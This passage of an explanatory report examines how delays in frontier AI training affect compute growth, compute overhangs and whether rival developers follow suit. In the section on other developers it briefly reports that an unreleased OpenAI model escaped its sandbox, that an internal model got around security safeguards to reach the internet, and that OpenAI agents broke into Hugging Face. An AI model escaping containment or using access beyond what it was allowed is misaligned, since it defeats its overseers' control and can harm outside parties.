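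| Persuading other developers to cancel too | Smaller at all of them | Smaller, with fewer buyers left to take the chips |

A developer that delays a training run can use the chips that arrive in the meantime. The compute of the five largest developers grew about 4.2x in 2025. If Anthropic's compute grows at that rate and it delays a run by six weeks, until January, it will have 18% more compute when the run starts, so it could train a larger model than it had planned. The delay postpones the world's largest run only if Anthropic would otherwise have set the record, and by at most six weeks. If a rival is two weeks behind Anthropic's original schedule, the record comes two weeks late.

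A developer that withdraws chips from frontier training can use them mainly to serve customers and do safety research, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper suggests that the US government could require developers to devote, for example, at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research. A developer that had been using half its compute to make its models more capable would have to cut that share to 5%, a 90% reduction, but would not have to give up any chips.

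Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, to stop them from passing off other research as safety work. A company that secretly used that share to improve its models would pay for the research and share the benefits with its competitors.

Such a rule could speed up the growth of the compute stock, because the developer could earn money by serving more customers and spend it on chips. The rule would still slow frontier training while it lasted, although companies might use the time to prepare training data and make their models cheaper to run.

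If a developer that would have bought 10% of next year's new chips instead bought none, other buyers would take many of those chips, and world production would fall by 2% to 5%. This estimate uses the earlier demand elasticity of 0.8 and a supply elasticity of 0.2 to 0.8, the range for one to two years. If the stock of chips would otherwise have grown from 16 million to 40 million H100-equivalents, it would reach later milestones 5 to 13 days late.

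A developer that holds back would have a larger effect if it persuaded others to do the same. The five largest developers held about 38% of the running stock at the end of 2025. If they would otherwise have bought 38% of next year's chips but instead bought none, production would fall by 11% to 23%, and later milestones would arrive about four to nine weeks late. Together they would give up less than four times as many chips as the single developer, but the delay would be about five times as long because fewer buyers would remain to replace them.

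These effects come from a single year's cuts. If the developers kept up the cuts for several years, manufacturers would also build fewer factories. A developer that wants to slow the growth of compute would therefore achieve much more by convincing its rivals to hold back than by delaying its own runs, though it may need to hold back itself to convince them.

### Compute overhang

When developers stop enlarging their training runs but keep buying chips, they create a compute overhang, which is available compute that isn't being used for large runs. This lets them make a later run much larger. If a developer froze its largest run for a year while its compute grew 4.2x, it could then train a model with 4.2 times as much compute using the same share of its chips. Without the freeze, its largest run would have grown about 5x, so the developer would make up most of the difference with a single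 run.

OpenAI has used the idea of a compute overhang to argue for building advanced AI sooner. In the February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many at the company thought the safest path was to start early and progress slowly, partly because starting early would leave less of an overhang. If the most capable systems arrived later, when far more chips existed, their developers might scale them up so quickly that society would have little time to adapt.

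The argument works only if the number of chips available later does not depend much on what OpenAI does now. But a developer that builds early also buys chips, and its success may lead others to buy more, as ChatGPT's probably did. OpenAI later planned the Stargate data centres. By trying to reduce the overhang, the company may have helped manufacturers produce many more of the chips that worried Altman.

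OpenAI could answer that other companies would have bought most of those chips anyway. If true, this replacement argument would support early development. But a company cannot consistently defend building early by saying that its purchases hardly affect the chip supply and also claim credit for expanding that supply.

Developers can accumulate unused improvements in their methods as well as chips. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that this will happen if developers limit their training runs but keep looking for better methods. Competitors could steal these improvements, or the developer could apply them all at once when the limit ends. Anthropic's six weeks of research before January create a small overhang of this kind.

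Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes restraint counterproductive only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. Developers might also lift their limits gradually, or never lift them, and then the jump would not happen. An overhang of six weeks is too small to matter much, but several years of frozen training runs and continued chip purchases could produce a very large jump.

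wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a forum essay in favour of building superintelligence, predicts almost the opposite. It argues that much of AI's recent growth depends on investors' enthusiasm, which would be hard to revive after a pause. If so, companies would stop buying chips during a pause and little overhang would build up, but the growth of compute would slow for a long time.

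Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay, eleven days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion. Other news may have moved the price, and six weeks is not a long pause. But the delay evidently did not scare investors away, and Anthropic has plenty of money to keep buying chips.

### Whether other developers follow

Amodei thinks good practices spread partly through hiring. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job, which would mislead other companies about its importance.

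A recent example is the adoption of embedded evaluators, independent inspectors with roughly the same access as a company's employees. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to admitting them without waiting for its rivals. Altman called it a great idea and promised that OpenAI would "do the same" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

This is good evidence that a safety practice can spread quickly, though OpenAI had its own reasons to adopt it. In July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Altman said the company had already been discussing a slower pace for weeks. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than postponing a model, because it requires almost no compute and gives customers no reason to leave.

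Amodei did not expect slower development to spread in the same way. His September plan saved limits on the pace of progress for a later step, which would require companies to coordinate and governments to help. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted an exemption from US antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from agreeing to such limits.

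OpenAI had slowed down before Anthropic. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Lotz (2026) says in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet.

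Anthropic may have followed OpenAI's example. It may also have had less to lose by waiting because its main rival had lost time too, or both companies may have responded to the same evidence of danger. Two delays a few months apart are not enough evidence to distinguish these explanations.

Hours after Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with companies adjusting those limits as safety methods improved. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, says they wanted common standards so that more cautious companies would not fall behind. OpenAI also said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. These statements support a joint slowdown, but they are much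 weaker evidence of imitation than a matching delay would have been.

Companies would also have to agree on what to limit. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies. It also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining, such as better reasoning. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman explained three proposals under discussion in the industry to employees, and predicts that OpenAI will find agreement difficult.

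Rivals can profit from one company's restraint. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. Anthropic is keeping its chips, so its delay doesn't free any for rivals, but it may give them customers. On OpenRouter, the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied, a typical frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks. If the share falls at a steady rate, a developer that replaces its model six weeks late loses about 29% of the share it had when the replacement was due. Anthropic would probably lose less than that, because large customers with contracts switch more slowly. The lost revenue would mostly go to competitors, who could spend it on compute.

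Restraint can also slow companies that do not want to cooperate. The AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Chinese models would then improve more slowly, but this would not stop Chinese companies from buying chips, and they might buy more if they saw a chance to catch up.

So far, a practice that required little sacrifice has spread from one leading developer to another within days, while delays that required more have come only from companies that had their own reasons for them. Amodei concedes, however, that setting an example still works to some extent for a company that is not the leader. Anthropic could therefore give up some of its lead in scale without losing all of its influence over other developers.

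### If three leading developers stopped

Some people think restraint would have a far larger effect if the right few companies took part. In an online forum discussion about whether Anthropic should stop on its own, one participant guessed that advanced AI might arrive 5 to 10 years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped. They reasoned that other companies were following these three, pursuing dead ends or not seriously trying to build such systems. For example, many researchers had been experimenting with the ideas behind o1, but other companies invested heavily only after OpenAI showed that the ideas worked. On this view, persuading any one of the three to stop would be valuable mainly as a step towards stopping them all.

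The participant was answering someone who doubted that Anthropic's stopping alone would make things meaningfully better. In another reply, someone went further than the participant and argued that a handful of researchers had made many of the breakthroughs, often by pursuing unpopular ideas. This person doubted that someone else would have had the idea for the first GPT model a month later if Alec Radford had not worked on it at OpenAI.

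The guess of a 5 to 10 year delay is an opinion without a calculation behind it. The three companies had about 28% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If all of it vanished and nobody replaced it, the world's stock would reach later milestones a little over four months late. The loss of their compute could therefore explain only a small part of the delay, and the rest would have to come from the loss of their ideas and their example.

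Judging by history, this loss would matter, but probably for less than five years. Cottier's best guess was that another developer would have needed only about six months to discover a model like GPT-3. Losing three leaders at once would be worse than losing one discovery, but Meta and xAI together had almost as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and much of what the three leaders have learned is already public. The leaders' researchers could also join Meta or xAI, or start new companies, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. If the second reply is right about how much a few people matter, the effect of a halt at three companies would last only as long as those people also stopped.
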